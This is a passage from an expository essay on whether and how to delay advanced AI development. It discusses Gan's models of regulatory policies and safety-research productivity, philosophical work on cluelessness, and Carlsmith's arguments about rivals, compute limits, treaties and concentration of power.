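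That is far more than is needed to break even. At 8.3% a month, a year of research removes about 64% of the risk. If research were only a sixth as productive, a year would still remove about 16%, just enough to break even for someone who counts only existing lives and puts the initial risk at 5%. (Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risks of 5–10%.) But the 8.3% applies to a period when AI can already do all the coding, so it may not apply to an earlier delay.

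#### Promising both a safe pace and a short delay

A regulator who wants to guarantee a result needs to know more than whether research passes a low threshold. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep each company's chance of causing a catastrophe to at most about 1.6% a month. The regulator also promises that no milestone will arrive more than twelve months late, so that a rival has no time to overtake.

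Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on the following arithmetic:

- Without any safety research, the last and most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
- If the company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.
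- Takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows twelve more, so 30 months are available.

Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, no policy can keep both promises unless research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

Even a productivity of 0.57 might not be enough, because the calculation assumes the company uses every chip for safety and none to build the next model. Gan found a workable policy that needs 0.69. Under this policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path a year late with one-eighth of its compute and uses the rest for safety. Whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69 is unknown. If half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies to the most capable models, the workable policy requires research to be more productive than Gan assumed.

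Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 0.57, so the sceptic is right that nobody can make this guarantee today. But the regulator needs only evidence that rules out the low values, not an exact figure. Ruling out more of them would also reduce what customers lose. A regulator who can rule out only values below 0.69 has to choose a policy under which customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. One who can rule out everything below Gan's assumed productivity can keep both promises with a loss of 4.1%.

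#### If safety research achieves nothing

If safety research is unproductive enough, a delay could be harmful. If it achieves nothing, slower development keeps the world exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's scenario, restricting capability research to 7.7% of a company's compute then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making the company use much older AI for its research raises it by 16.8 points.

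Gan also compared policies under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each policy so that it used a year of the leader's lead:

| Policy | Effect on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | from 74 points lower to 24 points higher |
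| Older AI for research | from 36 points lower to 12 points higher |

The policies that move compute into safety research early reduce the risk under all ten sets, though by very different amounts. The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger against a risk ceiling or a rule requiring older AI than against a pause spent on safety work. But Gan chose the ten sets, and they can't include one in which safety research achieves nothing, because the minimum shares would have increased the risk under that set.

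A regulator can also choose which quantity to leave uncertain. In Gan's model, a rule about how companies divide their compute causes the same delay whether safety research succeeds or fails, but its effect on risk varies. A risk ceiling limits the risk but leaves the delay uncertain, because development has to wait until the next model is safe enough. The ceiling reduces the lead by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Someone who mainly fears losing to a rival might therefore prefer a rule about compute, while someone who mainly fears an accident might prefer a ceiling.

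### Cluelessness

Some philosophers worry more generally that, even if we knew how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction, its other effects over the following centuries might be so large and so hard to predict that we couldn't say whether the delay was good overall. They call this cluelessness.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Any act that affects who is born could have effects like this, so Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about the total consequences of what we do.

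Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these cases are less troubling than they seem. The bandit has no reason to think that sparing the woman is more likely to lead to a dictator than to a great doctor, so he can let the two possibilities cancel out. She thought the serious cases were those in which we have specific reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, affects the size of the population, and there are arguments both that this is good and that it is bad.

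Delaying AI is one of these more serious cases. Carlsmith thinks a delay could give countries time to protect their checks and balances before AI makes a few people very powerful. But he also thinks that enforcing a delay internationally could concentrate power, and that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian countries. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper added that AI might leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which he considered worse than extinction. A delay that made this outcome more likely could do harm even if it lowered the risk of extinction.

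#### Using a range of probabilities

A forecaster can represent this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose someone thinks a year's delay could change existential risk by anything from a reduction of two percentage points to an increase of one, and has no reason to favour any figure in that range. A forecaster who wanted a single estimate might take the midpoint, a reduction of half a point, and support the delay. Someone who considers the midpoint arbitrary has no single estimate to rely on.

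In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2021) considers a rule for these situations that permits any action unless some alternative is better under every probability in the range. In the example, delaying is better at one end of the range and not delaying is better at the other, so the rule permits both. It would still permit both if the delay also lowered the risk by 0.01 points for certain, because the range would still run from a reduction to an increase. If the two options had been exactly equally good, the same 0.01-point reduction would have made delaying better.

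A break-even calculation can sometimes resolve the worry about cluelessness even when the range of estimates is wide. If the possible reductions ran from 0.2 to 3 points, every figure would be above Carlsmith's threshold of 0.1, so someone concerned with humanity's survival could support the delay without choosing a single estimate. Someone who counted only existing lives would need a narrower range, because their threshold of 0.75 lies inside this one.

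Extinction may also be easier to reason about than most distant events. Another participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper thought that governments already plan further ahead than they can foresee, such as when they design stores for nuclear waste. But he made an exception for extinction, because a country whose citizens are all dead will certainly have no future. This helps us judge how bad extinction would be, but not whether a particular delay makes it less likely or what else the delay would change.

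### Deciding without the measurements

People regularly act on estimates they can't check, and some think we should do the same here. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* takes no firm view on whether anyone should try to slow some AI research, but argues that the first guess should be a strong "probably", and that people should think carefully before dismissing the idea. But people have different first guesses. Someone who believes that technology produced most of humanity's progress would start with a strong presumption against slowing any of it. If the evidence is weak, people will end up close to where they started.

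The sceptic's argument also doesn't support going ahead at full speed. Anyone who opposes a delay because its harms outweigh the benefits of extra time is making a claim about how much risk a month of delay removes, which is the quantity that nobody can measure. Some opponents admit that humanity might need restraint to survive, and Carlsmith accuses them of saying, in effect, that "our plan is to die" in those scenarios. This is a little unfair, since an opponent might accept that danger to avoid others that restraint would create. Carlsmith acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote.

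If neither side can prove its case, much depends on who has to. One could argue that legislators should have to justify a law that forces companies to stop work, or that developers should have to justify exposing everyone to the risk. Häggström takes the second view when he asks for the world's consent. Better measurements wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about fairness.

#### Keeping the option to slow down

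A government could also prepare to slow AI without deciding to do so, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Preparation might include ways to monitor large data centres, or officials who can judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a year's delay is equally likely to lower existential risk by two percentage points or to raise it by two. If the government has to decide immediately, a delay doesn't reduce the risk on average. If it can first find out which effect a delay would have, it can delay only when that would help, which lowers the risk by an average of one percentage point.

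That gain depends on the evidence arriving in time. A government could also use the monitoring set up in preparation to control its citizens. A government that has stopped AI development may find it hard to restart it. Bostrom describes how a delay could go on forever without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

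Carlsmith would prefer a series of smaller decisions to one long pause. At each stage, a developer would need to show that its next model was safe enough, and the regulator would compare the risk of going ahead with the downsides of delaying further. Nobody would have to estimate the benefit of the whole delay in advance. He opposes requiring formal proof or near-universal agreement that a model is safe, because other dangers continue while developers try to meet such a standard.

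### When restraint is worth its costs

Carlsmith believes a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years. He is less sure about the real world, because the value of restraint there depends on what rivals do, how long the restriction lasts and what it takes to enforce it.

He illustrates the effect of rivals with an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival country does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is going to rush, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is going to hold back. Both countries could therefore have good reason to hold back, even without an enforceable agreement, provided each expected the other to do so. This wouldn't work if one government thought AI posed no such danger. The sceptic's list of unknowns should therefore include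 the rival's reaction, which could matter more than the risk removed in a typical month.

How long a restriction can last depends partly on algorithmic progress, which is much harder to monitor than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project that escaped the restriction with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from five to fourteen months, so the project with a tenth of the compute could take from about seventeen months to nearly four years. The pause could also change the rate of algorithmic progress.

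Carlsmith concludes that limits on compute could probably hold for a few years but perhaps not for decades. That is no great problem if the most important safety research takes only a few years, but if it takes several decades, a pause is likely to fail before researchers finish. For the same reason, he doubts plans to stop AI until people have improved human intelligence enough to solve the safety problems themselves, since he expects most methods of improving it to take more than ten years.

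International approval of new models would bring another difficulty, because inspectors might need to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether its model was safe. If some inspectors worked for a rival country, those secrets could reach hidden projects there and help them catch up sooner. A national regulator could avoid much of this problem, which is one reason Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic rules than about treaties.

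Carlsmith's greatest concern is that countries might enforce restraint by putting all advanced AI development into a single project, or by giving one country overwhelming military power. The break-even calculation can include these risks. If a treaty raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, and someone considered such a dictatorship half as bad as extinction, the treaty would have to reduce extinction risk by an extra half a percentage point to be worthwhile. That is five times his threshold for a year's delay. He doesn't estimate how much a treaty would raise the chance of dictatorship, and he points out that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power.
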